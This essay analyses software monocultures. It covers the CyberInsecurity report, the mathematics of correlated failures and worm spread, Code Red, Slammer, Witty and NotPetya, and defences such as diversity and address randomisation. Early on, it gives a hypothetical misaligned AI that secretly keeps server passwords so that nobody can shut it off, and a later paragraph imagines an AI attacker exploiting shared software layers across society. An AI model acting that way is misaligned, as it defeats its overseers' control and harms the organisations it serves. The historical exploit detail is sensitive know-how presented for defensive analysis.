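# How Shared Software and AI Models Multiply the Reach of a Single Exploit

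## What a software monoculture is and where the warning came from

A software monoculture is a population of systems that run the same software, or depend on the same model or platform, and so share its flaws. The word comes from farming, where it means a large area planted with one variety of a single crop. Security specialists borrowed it because the danger looks much the same, in that what defeats one member of the population can defeat the others. They had desktop operating systems in mind, especially Microsoft Windows. The idea now also covers cloud platforms and AI models, which thousands of organisations can depend on at once.

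### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary applies to one early case, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. On 2 November 1988 it got into computers across the Internet, which then had about 60,000 hosts. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes how it got in.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. The worm's author found one in the finger daemon, a small service that answered queries about a machine's users. The daemon copied each request into a fixed space in memory without checking the length, so an overlong request overwrote memory that controlled what the program did next. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. The worm's exploit was a request whose excess text made the machine run the worm's code. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers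 can use before a fix exists. The finger flaw was a zero-day until the evening of 3 November, when Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a corrected version of the daemon. His correction was a patch, a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It protected only the machines on which someone had installed it, and sites that had disconnected from the network in alarm could not get it promptly.

A hospital whose 5,000 desktops all run the same release of Windows is a small monoculture. With AI, sameness begins with the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. Two firms that download the same weights run the same model, even if their products have different names. A model family is a set of AI models that share weights, a base model or a training lineage. If two companies further train the same base model, one to make a coding assistant and the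 other a customer-service agent, all three models belong to one family. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, a system that a company uses to maintain its servers might secretly keep copies of the passwords so that nobody can switch it off.

### The layers at which systems can be identical

Software is built in layers, and two systems can share one layer but differ in the rest. The operating system manages the hardware and runs other programs; a cash machine and an office desktop may both run Windows. Above it are libraries, ready-made code that programmers include in their own programs, and language runtimes, which execute programs written in a given language. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep logs, exposed products from many unrelated vendors. A payroll service and a photo-sharing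 site may rent machines from the same cloud platform and depend on its control plane, the part that manages identities, permissions and machines for all customers. A legal research tool and a shop's chatbot may send their text to the same AI model.

The 1988 Morris worm showed that computers from different makers can share a flaw. Sun and Digital Equipment (the maker of the VAX) sold different computers, but Sun's system and the Berkeley Unix that many VAXes ran both included a mail program with the same debugging feature switched on, and the worm used it against both. Its finger exploit, built for the VAX, failed on Suns. Bain, Faatz and colleagues, who examined the worm and later attacks, explain that an attack on Microsoft's mail program does not affect Unix mail programs, but a browser or networking protocol used on both kinds of machine gives them a common point of failure. Counting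 brands therefore overstates diversity, which depends on the number of different implementations at the layer where the flaw lies.

### The argument of CyberInsecurity

The warning about software monocultures predates the term. Eichin and Rochlis listed "Diversity is good" among their lessons from the 1988 worm. They observed that its author had targeted the most widespread operating system and the two most popular machine types, yet most machines on the network were never in danger. They compared this to genetic diversity in one sentence but didn't develop the comparison. In 1997 the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed artificial diversity, which means deliberately introducing differences between copies of the same program.

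*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) turned the warning into a public policy argument. Dan Geer, the lead author, was chief technology officer of the security consultancy @stake. His six co-authors included Bruce Schneier, founder of the firm Counterpane, and the consultant Perry Metzger.

Geer and colleagues begin with society's dependence on networked computers, which run power, food distribution, air traffic control and banking. A threat to these computers is therefore a threat to society, and attackers who seize them can also put them to use. Geer and colleagues combine 50% yearly growth in the number of connected machines with a doubling of computing power per dollar every eighteen months. They conclude that the computing power available to attackers doubles every ten months if a constant share of machines is open to misuse, but they assume that constant share rather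 than measure it. They also give a growth factor of 2.7 a year, which does not match, since doubling every ten months is a factor of about 2.3 a year.

In their view, an attack threatens a whole society only if it hits a unique and indispensable machine or cascades from one machine to the next. A state can assign experts to protect an airport's flight control, but it can't do this for the home and office machines at the edge of the network, where growth is fastest and users have the least skill. The Slammer and Nimda worms spread quickly there because nearly every computer had the same vulnerabilities, which left the attackers little to guess.

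Adding identical spare machines doesn't protect against a shared exploit. A second server guards against random breakdowns, since two independent machines seldom break on the same day, but an exploit that works on one server also works on an identical one. Such failures are correlated, meaning they occur together more often than they would if each system failed independently. Geer and colleagues recommend diversification, with more than one kind of computer and more than one operating system.

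In their account, complexity and customer lock-in made this monoculture both flawed and durable. They use a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the volume of code. Estimates gave Microsoft's operating systems four to six times as much code as competing systems, from which they infer 15 to 35 times as many flaws. That figure is a guess, since it isn't based on a count of vulnerabilities. Their point about repair is firmer. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by 16 September 2003, roughly one every six days. Ordinary users could not keep up, and operators of critical systems delayed patches to test them because patches often introduced new flaws. This left an unpatched tail, the share of systems that remain vulnerable long after a patch comes out. Slammer, for example, exploited a vulnerability whose patch was already six months old.

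Lock-in kept customers with Microsoft. The company connected its applications to Windows through undocumented interfaces that it could change at will, so rivals could not easily write substitutes. Customers who wanted to leave still had to exchange files with Office users. The market research firm IDC estimated that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

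The remedies follow from the diagnosis:

- Governments should let no operating system exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government itself.
- Microsoft should have to offer Office and its other main programs on rival platforms, or else publish its protocols and interfaces so that others could write alternatives.
- If governments chose to regulate the monopoly and not dismantle it, users whom security flaws harmed should be able to sue.

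Geer and colleagues reject splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company because it would leave two monopolies and the same uniform population of computers.

Their claim that the 50% cap would "moot monoculture risk" is too strong. Under the cap, one exploit can still reach half of an industry's machines, and two can reach all of them. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), a preprint on the theory of software flaws, makes the general point that if three or four software stacks account for 90% of machines, one exploit per stack puts 90% at risk. This is a conditional claim, not a measurement, but it suggests that a cap multiplies the attacker's work only by a small number. The cap also applies only to operating systems, so it doesn't cover a library that runs on all of them.

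### Uniformity and market power

*CyberInsecurity* makes a technical claim and an economic one. The technical claim is that identical machines share vulnerabilities, so one exploit can reach them all. The economic claim is that Microsoft used its market power to lock in customers, and in doing so made its software more complex and therefore less secure. Either claim could be true without the other. The mail program of 1988 came from a university and created a shared flaw without a monopoly. A monopolist could also, in principle, ship copies of its software that differ from one another.

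The authors made this distinction themselves when they spoke to reporters. Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, reported that Metzger said "it would be the same problem" if every machine on earth ran Mac OS X, and that Schneier declined to put any of the blame on Microsoft. They were less restrained in the text itself. Its summary attributes the prevalence of flaws in Microsoft's products to monopoly power, though the closing pages extend the argument to any company with similar dominance.

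Uniformity can also arise without coercion. A column in Communications of the ACM describes a "tragedy of the (security) commons" in which each buyer gains from the popular product and its ready support, while the Internet as a whole would be safer with more variety. If so, antitrust action would not be enough, because customers would drift back to a common choice. Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, recorded two related replies. Microsoft's spokesman complained that the authors had left out the advantages of a monoculture. Chris Wysopal of @stake remarked that flaws in TCP/IP, the protocol suite that all Internet computers share, had never led anyone to rip it out. Later criticism included ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) and *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021), whose simulations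 showed that diversity does not necessarily improve security.

### Publication and Geer's dismissal

Opponents could easily answer the report by pointing to its publisher. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade group whose members included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle, issued it on 24 September 2003. The CCIA added an introduction that accuses Microsoft of using complexity to shut out competitors illegally. According to Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003), the CCIA's president said the association had no part in developing the content, and Geer called the work a "personal initiative" that neither the CCIA nor any third party had funded. An Associated Press story, *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism* (Bridis, 2003), nevertheless described the CCIA as the funder. Microsoft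 was one of the founders of Americans for Technology Leadership, the group that attacked the report most loudly.

Geer lost his job within a day. On Thursday 25 September @stake, whose clients included Microsoft, announced that he no longer worked there and dated his departure to Tuesday, the day before publication. The company told Bridis in a statement that the document did not match its views and that it had not sanctioned Geer's part in it. But an unnamed @stake official told Computerworld that the issue was "ethics and respect for clients", not the content. Company officials also told Fisher that they had not known of the paper until it appeared, which is hard to reconcile with a departure dated the day before.

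Both companies denied that Microsoft was involved in Geer's dismissal. Fisher (2003) interviewed Geer the following Monday for *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*. Geer did not believe that the stated facts fitted together, but he conceded that Microsoft's role "will be forever impossible to ascertain". The press accounts from that week do not establish whether Microsoft was involved. Geer also said he had asked nine academic security experts to sign the paper and all had declined, calling it "too hot for their position". One of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins, gave other reasons.

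### How far the farming analogy holds

Geer and colleagues thought the case against monoculture was as obvious in computing as in farming. In the standard agricultural example, a fungus destroyed more than 15% of the American maize crop in 1970. Condon, Leng and colleagues (2013) explain the mechanism in *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*. Breeders favoured a type of maize that cannot pollinate itself, because it spared them from removing the tassels. That type also carried a gene for a protein that one toxin can attack. The fungus had been a minor pest for decades until a new race appeared with the genes to make that toxin.

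Much of this applies to software. Growers accepted uniformity because it was cheap, and the flaw was hidden inside a feature they wanted. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* quotes a critic who complained in 1979 that the many brands of maize had disguised their common genetics. Condon and colleagues describe a worse case from the 1940s, when breeders gave oats a gene against crown rust, and apparently the same gene left the oats vulnerable to another fungus. A defence that everyone adopts is itself a shared component. By common estimates, about 90% of the maize crop was of the susceptible type, but that share is only an upper limit on the loss, not a prediction of it.

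The analogy fails because attackers choose which software to study, whereas a fungus spreads by wind and rain and its new races arise by chance. Attackers gain the most from studying popular software, so uniformity makes someone more likely to find a flaw and also increases the damage that follows. The blight took a summer to travel from the southern states to Minnesota, but an attacker can hold an exploit back and use it everywhere on the same day.

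Attackers can also prepare for a mix of systems. The Morris worm carried separate code for Suns and VAXes, and Nimda could spread through any of five vulnerabilities. *Optimizing Plant Disease Management in Agricultural Ecosystems Through Rational In-Crop Diversification* describes potato experiments in which mixed varieties reduced late blight and slowed the pathogen's evolution. Mixing software does not guarantee the same protection, because an attacker who encounters a second system can write a second exploit.

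Software also differs from maize in that it can be repaired after release, which favours the defender. Nobody can alter maize that is already growing, so farmers had to wait for the next season and plant different seed. A software maker can issue a patch, and uniformity helps because one patch fits every copy. Bostic's patch for the finger flaw was out about a day after the worm. But a patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and each organisation installs patches on its own schedule. Slammer's victims had had six months to install the patch.

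A capable AI attacker, whether misaligned or under someone's orders, would be working against those schedules. If it could search several widely shared layers for flaws at once, it would not have to compromise hospitals, banks and ministries one by one. Uniformity might give it simultaneous openings across society that separate defenders could not close in time.

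## How one exploit scales with the number of identical systems

Suppose 1,000 organisations each run one server, and each server has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. On average, ten servers are compromised per year. This average is the same whether the servers run identical software or completely different software, so the added danger of identical software must come from years in which far more than ten are compromised.

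### Average losses and worst cases

Let N be the number of systems and p the probability that any one of them fails. The expected number of failures is Np, because averages add up however the failures are related. The variance, which measures how widely outcomes scatter around the average, has two parts. Each system contributes p(1-p) by itself. Each pair of systems adds something more if the two tend to fail together, and the amount depends on their correlation r, which is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when the systems always fail together. If one counts every pair in both orders, there are N(N-1) of these additions, each equal to rp(1-p). The total is:

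Variance = Np(1-p)[1 + (N-1)r]

With N = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the mean number of failures a year is 10 at every value of r. The standard deviation is about 3 at r = 0, 32 at r = 0.1 and 99 at r = 1. If the systems are independent, the chance of 30 or more failures in a year is below one in a million. At r = 1, a year with ten failures is impossible, because either no systems fail, as happens in 99 years out of 100, or all 1,000 do.

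Because the formula multiplies r by N-1, even a weak correlation accounts for most of the variance in a large population. At r = 0.1, the pairs account for 99% of it. When failures are independent, the total varies less relative to its mean as the population grows, which is why an insurer can cover thousands of houses against fire. At r = 0.1, however, the standard deviation stays above three times the mean no matter how many systems there are.

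The value of r does not determine how likely the worst case is. If the systems either all fail or all survive in one year out of ten and fail independently in the other nine, r is 0.1 and all 1,000 fail together about once in 1,000 years. If the risk to all of them instead rises and falls together from year to year, r can also be 0.1, but a total loss almost never happens. Anyone who quotes a correlation for software failures therefore also has to explain how the shared failures arise.

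These calculations hold p fixed, but uniformity can raise or lower it. Attackers prefer popular targets, which raises p. Geer described the opposite effect in ACM Queue, where identical machines are so much easier to manage that an organisation might actually control the risk on all of them. If good management cuts p fivefold, to 0.002, the mean falls to 2, but at r = 1 the standard deviation is still about 45, and every system is compromised in one year out of 500. A company with good insurance might accept that trade-off, but it is worse for a society whose hospitals and power companies need to stand in for each other.

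### How many exploits an attacker needs

An exploit for one product can reach at most that product's share of the machines. If each machine runs one product, exploits for k different products can reach at most the sum of their shares. If one product has an 80% share, a single exploit can reach 80% of the machines. With five products at 20% each, an attacker needs four exploits to reach 80% and five to reach every machine.

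To reach 80% of the machines in a market split equally among five products, an attacker needs working exploits for four products at once. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a working exploit for any given product in a year, independently of the others. The chance of being able to reach 80% of the machines is then 10% with one dominant product and about 1 in 2,200 with five equal products. The chance of having at least one exploit, however, rises from 10% to 41%, so the diverse market has small breaches more often and large ones far more rarely. Anything that makes exploits easier to find, including AI systems, narrows the relative gap in the risk of large breaches. If the chance per product is 50%, the attacker can reach 80% of the machines with probability 50% when one product dominates and 19% when there are five equal products.

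This example assumes that the five products have independent flaws, which may overstate the protection diversity gives. If all five share a library, a single exploit for a flaw in that library could work against all of them.

Market share is also only an upper limit on an exploit's reach. Schneier on Security's *Software Monoculture* reports that the Storm worm reached between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%. Some of the others had up-to-date antivirus software or were on locked-down networks.

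### The growth equation for a worm

An exploit has to reach each machine it compromises. A worm automates this, because every machine it infects starts attacking others. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) calculated how fast a worm spreads, starting with Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's IIS web server software in the summer of 2001.

Let N now be the number of vulnerable machines and a the fraction of them that the worm has already infected. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine can find and take over per hour at the start, when hardly any others carry the worm. At a later moment there are Na infected machines. Each would take over K more per hour, but a fraction a of its hits land on machines that already carry the worm, so it gains only K(1-a). In a short time dt the number of new infections is therefore:

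N da = (Na) K(1-a) dt

Dividing by N and by dt gives the growth equation:

da/dt = Ka(1-a)

Its solution is an S-shaped curve. Early on, the infected population grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/K hours. Growth slows once many probes hit machines that are already infected. The infected fraction a then approaches 1, so the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine.

If the worm picks its targets at random, K rises with its scanning speed and with the number of machines running the vulnerable software. Say an infected machine probes s addresses an hour, out of the roughly 4.3 billion (2^32) in the Internet's original address system. Each probe has an N/2^32 chance of hitting a vulnerable machine, so K = sN/2^32. Staniford and colleagues concluded that worm authors would concentrate on uniform, widely deployed services, which offer faster spread as well as more victims.

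Halving the number of vulnerable machines halves K. With Code Red's figures, K = 1.8 per hour and N = 359,000, a worm that starts on a single machine needs about 7 hours to infect half the population. If N is half as large, it needs about 13 hours to infect half of the smaller population. Diversity delays that point by about six hours and protects the machines that no longer run the vulnerable product, but it doesn't stop the worm, because infected machines in this equation never stop spreading it.

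That last feature is an assumption. Staniford and colleagues also assume that nobody patches during the outbreak, that all machines scan equally fast and that a worm can reach any machine from any other. A worm dies out if owners clean and patch machines faster than each infected one finds new victims. A smaller population of vulnerable machines could therefore be enough to stop a slow outbreak, but it could hardly stop one that is over within minutes.

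### Code Red, Slammer and Witty

Code Red, Slammer and Witty are good tests because researchers measured these worms as they spread. The measurements rely mostly on network telescopes, which are blocks of unused Internet addresses where nearly all arriving traffic is suspicious. The main accounts are *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy), *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) and *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004). *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) also reconstructs the Witty outbreak.

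| | Code Red | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of outbreak | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 | 19 March 2004 |
| Software attacked | Microsoft IIS | Microsoft SQL Server and its desktop version | Firewall products of Internet Security Systems |
| Machines infected | 359,000 | At least 75,000 | About 12,000 |
| Time taken | Under 14 hours | About 10 minutes | 45 to 75 minutes |
| Share of vulnerable machines | Nearly all | Over 90% | About 90% |
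| Age of the patch | 23 days | About 6 months | 1 day |

Code Red fits the equation well. Staniford and colleagues matched the curve to hourly counts of probes at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and obtained K = 1.8 per hour. The formula for K also gives 1.8 with 359,000 vulnerable machines and a scan rate of about six addresses a second, the rate given in the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. The agreement may be partly luck, since Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes a second, which would give 3.3.

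A first version of the worm had attacked the same machines with the same exploit a week earlier, but it barely spread because its random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. The number of machines that share a flaw limits how many a worm can infect, and the attacker's competence determines how many of those it reaches.

Code Red also did not reach most copies of IIS. Staniford and colleagues put the number of IIS servers at about 3 million, roughly 26% of all web servers, and the 359,000 infected machines equal about 12% of those 3 million. The comparison is rough because a survey of websites would miss office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server, and Moore and colleagues suspected that many victims were such machines.

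The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July and start again on 1 August. Its code was unchanged, but many owners had patched in between, so the restart showed how the same worm spread through a smaller vulnerable population. Staniford (2001), in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, fitted the same curve that evening and found K = 0.7. If the scanning rate was the same, the vulnerable population had shrunk to a little under 40% of its July size. Moore and colleagues found a smaller decline. They counted about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, 77% of the July figure, and found in a survey that about 32% of July's victims had installed the patch by then. On either estimate, the worm spread more slowly and infected fewer machines than in July, but still came close to saturation within the day.

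Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer, but Slammer fit into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its network link allowed. Early in the outbreak, infected machines averaged about 4,000 scans a second, some 670 times Code Red's six. Slammer's vulnerable population was only about a fifth as large. Multiplying the two ratios gives a K about 140 times as high as Code Red's, or 4.2 per minute.

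Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, give a higher K of about 7 per minute and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. These figures are inconsistent under the equation, since K = 7 implies a doubling time of 6 seconds, while 8.5 seconds implies K = 4.9. Their doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red is also too long for K = 1.8 per hour, which implies 23 minutes. The conclusion still holds, because with any of these figures Slammer's faster scanning far outweighed its smaller population.

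Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 addresses infected by Slammer in the first half hour. This count is a lower bound because flaws in the worm's random number generator hid some infected machines from their monitors. The flaws also prevented an accurate count in the first minutes. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's packets, which relieved the congestion but didn't limit the spread, because it was already over.

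Slammer also did damage beyond the machines it infected. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic saturated links and crashed network equipment. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. A vulnerable product's share limits how many machines an exploit can compromise, but not how many people lose a service they depend on.

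In the same article, Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines or fewer in under an hour. Attackers had previously had little reason to write worms for software that ran on so few machines, because random probes would so rarely find one.

Witty proved them right fourteen months later, with a population of about 12,000 vulnerable machines, or one in every 360,000 Internet addresses. Like Slammer, it sent single packets as fast as the link allowed. At the peak, an average infected machine sent 970 a second. That gives a K of about 10 per hour, more than five times Code Red's, even though Witty's population was one thirtieth the size. Shannon and Moore found that most of the vulnerable machines were infected after 45 minutes.

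The worm missed some vulnerable machines because of a programming error. Kumar and colleagues reconstructed its random number generator and found that it could never produce about 10% of all addresses. Those addresses were scattered fairly evenly, so about a tenth of the vulnerable machines were probably safe.

Those owners were more careful than most, since the software Witty exploited was their firewall. They had one day to install the patch before the worm struck. Witty destroyed data by overwriting random parts of their disks, and half the infected machines were inactive after twelve hours, which Shannon and Moore attribute mainly to crashes caused by the worm. Using a less common product had not protected these owners from a fast worm.

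Witty also had a head start. The telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for random scanning from one source. Shannon and Moore inferred that the attacker had used either a prepared list of targets or machines already under the attacker's control. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes the prepared list and points out that most of the early victims were in an address range of Fort Huachuca, an Army base in Arizona. Kumar and colleagues also concluded that the worm had first targeted a US military base. The head start mattered because, at K = 10 per hour, a worm takes nearly half an hour to grow from one infected machine to 110.

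Staniford and colleagues described the use of target lists in 2002. An attacker surveys the Internet in advance and gives the worm a list of likely victims, and each copy passes part of its list to the next machine it infects. In their simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a list of 10,000 addresses combined with fast, coordinated scanning shortened the outbreak to about 15 minutes. They estimated that a worm with a list of all 12.6 million web servers then on the Internet could take under thirty seconds to infect the 3 million that ran IIS. This estimate was for a hypothetical worm and left out the congestion that slowed Slammer. Still, it shows that the protection a small population offers depends heavily on random scanning, since a worm with a full list of targets doesn't have to search for them.

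### Geer's calculation for a single company

The worm equation assumes that any machine on the Internet can reach any other. Most organisations put a firewall between their own machines and the rest of the Internet, so an attacker first needs a way in. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, a December 2005 article for the magazine of the USENIX computing association, Geer calculated how small each employee's risk must be to keep a company safe.

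Let x be the probability that one employee's machine picks up an infection over the whole period of the threat, and y the number of employees. The chance that a given machine stays clean is 1-x, and the chance that all of them do is (1-x)^y. The chance that at least one infection gets in is therefore 1-(1-x)^y. Geer set this to 50% and solved for x:

x = 1 - 0.5^(1/y)

If each of a company's 5,000 employees has about a 1 in 7,200 chance of letting in an infection, the company has about an even chance of being infected. For a company with 100,000 employees, a chance of about 1 in 144,000 per employee is enough. Geer translated these odds into websites, of which there were about 25 million at the time. If each employee visited one site at random, about 3,400 infected sites would give the smaller company an even chance of infection, and about 175 would do the same for the larger one.

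This calculation doesn't use market share. It reflects monoculture only through Geer's explicit assumption that an infection spreads to everything inside once it gets in, which security people call a "soft chewy interior". If the 5,000-person company had split its machines evenly between two platforms, and no infection could cross from one to the other, each half would have a 29% chance of going down, and both would go down in about 9% of cases. The expected loss would fall from 50% of the machines to 29%. Diversity therefore lowers the average loss as well as the variance when one infection causes others, whereas in the variance formula, with a fixed p, it left the average unchanged.

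The formula also overstates the risk by assuming that employees browse independently, when colleagues tend to visit the same sites. In the extreme case where all 5,000 visited the same random site, the company's risk would be 1 in 7,200 instead of 1 in 2. This correlation makes a breach less likely, though correlation among the systems behind the firewall makes a breach worse when it happens.

Two other figures in the article deserve caution. Geer estimated that attackers controlled about 15% of the world's desktops, based on Symantec's count of 30,000 newly captured machines a day, an average of 100 days before repair and a total of 200 million PCs. Those inputs give 3 million captured machines, or 1.5%, so he seems to have slipped by a factor of ten. He also cited work by Sean Gorman of George Mason University, which found that the situation worsens sharply once a single platform reaches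 43% of the communicating machines. The random-scanning equation has no such threshold, since K rises in proportion to N, and Witty spread among machines that made up far less than 43% of the total.

### WannaCry, NotPetya and stolen passwords

Two outbreaks in 2017 tested the weak defenses inside networks. WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June both used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in an old version of Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a patch in March, as BeyondTrust's *NotPetya ransomware* notes, so neither attack needed a zero-day. WannaCry scanned random Internet addresses, much as Code Red had, and found enough unpatched machines to spread.

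NotPetya spread differently. Gofman (2017), a security researcher at Microsoft, reported that the first infections seemed to come through the update service of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian finance application. The British security company NCC Group observed that NotPetya then contacted only machines on the same internal network. It could reach them through EternalBlue, but it also carried a tool for extracting passwords from memory and a copy of PsExec, which administrators use to run commands on other Windows machines.

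These tools made a single unpatched machine dangerous to all its neighbours. NotPetya could take over that machine with EternalBlue and collect the login details in its memory. If an administrator had recently logged in there, even briefly, the administrator's details might still be in memory. NotPetya could then use them to log in to other machines, even fully patched ones, because the details were valid.

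It is unclear from the outbreak itself how many victims were infected through the exploit and how many through stolen credentials. NCC Group later built a harmless imitation of the malware, called EternalGlue, and released it on an isolated part of a customer's engineering network. Starting from one machine with low privileges, it found and took over three unpatched machines. Within ten minutes it had spread through the department's network using recovered or stolen credentials, and two minutes later it had taken over the domain controller, the server that manages everyone's accounts. When the customer stopped the test after 45 minutes, it had infected all 107 machines.

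This result comes from one company's own test of one network, and a network with more unpatched machines would have lost more of them to the exploit. Still, it shows that a defender can learn only so much from the count of exploits. The rule that an exploit reaches at most its product's share applies only to the machines the exploit opens directly. The attack reached the others through a different similarity, since the machines all ran Windows and trusted the same administrator accounts. A defender who counted only unpatched machines would have rated this network as 3% exposed.

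## How far differences between systems stop an exploit

Two computers that run the same product are rarely identical, so an exploit that works on one may fail on the other. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) criticised an argument he had co-signed seven years earlier for treating computers as if they were all alike. He wrote that they have different firewalls, antivirus programs, patches and settings.

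### Differences inside the same product

A network attack must complete several steps, and a difference between two machines matters only if it breaks one of them.

| Step of the attack | Difference that can make it fail | Example | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the program | Network exposure | A firewall drops the request | Enter through another machine on the inside |
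| Trigger the flaw | Version and patch level | The owner has installed the patch | Find a flaw that several versions share |
| Trigger the flaw | Settings and installed parts | The administrator has removed the flawed service | Find a flaw in a part that everyone needs |
| Take control of the program | Build | Another compiler has put the code at different addresses | Carry the right addresses for each common build |
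| Do something useful with it | Permissions and security tools | The program runs under an account with few rights | Add a second exploit that raises those rights |

A server's settings and exposure can greatly change how many flaws an attacker can use against it. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, studied 2,270 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database listed for eleven server operating systems between 1994 and 2011, and counted how many would remain on three kinds of server. A "fat" server has most of the software available for the system. A "thin" server has no applications except the service it provides. An "isolated thin" server is also kept in a locked room and refuses remote logins, so only flaws that an attacker can use over the network still count. Debian, a version of Linux, had 213 flaws on a fat server,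 65 on a thin one and 28 on an isolated thin one. Across the eleven systems, the isolated thin set-up removed between 59% and 89% of the listed flaws. However, the count gives every flaw equal weight, and the flaws that remain are those an attacker can use remotely.

Running different versions of the same operating system protects less than running different operating systems. Of the 334 flaws that Garcia and colleagues counted in Windows Server 2008, 282 also affected Windows Server 2003, because the newer release inherited much of its code from the older one. A company that ran both releases would have had little protection against a zero-day.

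Differences between builds give the least protection. Vendors send the same compiled program to every customer, so there are few builds, and an attacker can download each one and study it in advance.

### From random padding to randomised addresses

If vendors made every copy slightly different, an attacker could no longer prepare in this way. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, observed that computers are more alike than they need to be. A programming language defines what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where in memory a variable goes. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, usually settle these details the same way. Forrest and colleagues wanted the details to be chosen at random for each copy. Users would notice no change, but an exploit that relied on one of those details would fail on most machines.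 They suggested inserting instructions that do nothing, shuffling blocks of code, and renaming the calls that programs use to ask the operating system for services.

Forrest and colleagues tested one of these ideas on a buffer overflow, the kind of flaw that the Morris worm exploited in the finger daemon. In this attack, an overlong input replaces the return address, a stored value that determines which instructions run next. The attacker has to know the distance from the start of the buffer to the return address, and the address of the code they want to run. Forrest and colleagues modified the compiler gcc to add between 8 and 64 bytes of padding, in steps of 8, to each sizeable block of memory on the stack, where programs keep return addresses and temporary data. When they recompiled the Linux printing program lpr this way, a known exploit against it stopped working. Two other programs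 compiled this way ran at almost the same speed as before, and the padding seemed to need 10 to 15% more stack space.

The padding could take only eight values, so an attacker who knew the scheme and had to get past only one padded block would guess right about once in eight tries. The attacker's code also stayed at a predictable address, because Linux kept a second copy of the input in a standard place. Forrest and colleagues recognised this weakness and planned to randomise that location too.

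Address randomisation (ASLR) shifts each main region of a program's memory by its own random offset every time the program starts. An attacker who wants to use a function in a shared library then has to guess the library's offset. PaX, an early version of ASLR for Linux, used 16 random bits for this offset on 32-bit computers, which gave 65,536 possible values. The lowest 12 bits of an address had to stay fixed because the system handles memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, and PaX did not randomise the top 4 so that programs could still obtain large blocks of memory.

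A memory leak, a flaw that reveals part of a program's memory to the attacker, removes this protection. Everything in a region moves together, so the distances inside it never change. If an attacker knows from a copy of the library that one function lies 5,000 bytes after another, and the program leaks the first function's address, the attacker can add 5,000 to find the second. One leaked address locates the whole region without guessing. Getting that address can be hard, since the attacked program has to send it back across the network.

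### The 2004 test and the move to 64-bit computers

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, measured how long an attacker without a leak would need. They attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine protected by PaX. Their version of Apache had no known buffer overflow, so they added one, modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle module. Each request contained a guess at the address of a library function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the process that handled the request, and Apache started a new one with the same memory layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. From this they learned the library's random offset, and could then call any function in the library and run their own commands. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average and ranged from 29 to 810.

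Even changing the layout after every crash slows the attack only as much as adding one random bit. With n random bits there are 2^n possible layouts. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can try the offsets in order and needs about 2^(n-1) guesses on average, which is 32,768 for n = 16. If the layout changes after every crash, each guess has a 1 in 2^n chance of success, and the average doubles to 2^n, or 65,536. Each additional random bit also doubles the work. Shacham and colleagues thought that 32-bit systems could randomise at most 20 bits while a program runs, which would have stretched the average attack to just under an hour.

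On the Dailydave mailing list, a poster named Brad objected that the figure of 216 seconds depended on Apache accepting 150 connections at once, which other services would not do. Shacham and colleagues state that this number limited their speed, but it was Apache's default setting. Against a service that handled one connection at a time, the same attack would take about nine hours if the time grew in proportion. Brad's objection is fair about the speed, but the slower service would still not be safe.

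"On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization" concludes that on 32-bit systems ASLR only slows worms down a little. The effect depends on the worm. A machine infected with Code Red needed about 33 minutes to take over its next victim, so the additional 216 seconds needed to get past ASLR would hardly have mattered. Slammer initially took about 14 seconds per victim, so the same delay would have cut its speed by a factor of 16, unless each copy attacked many machines in parallel.

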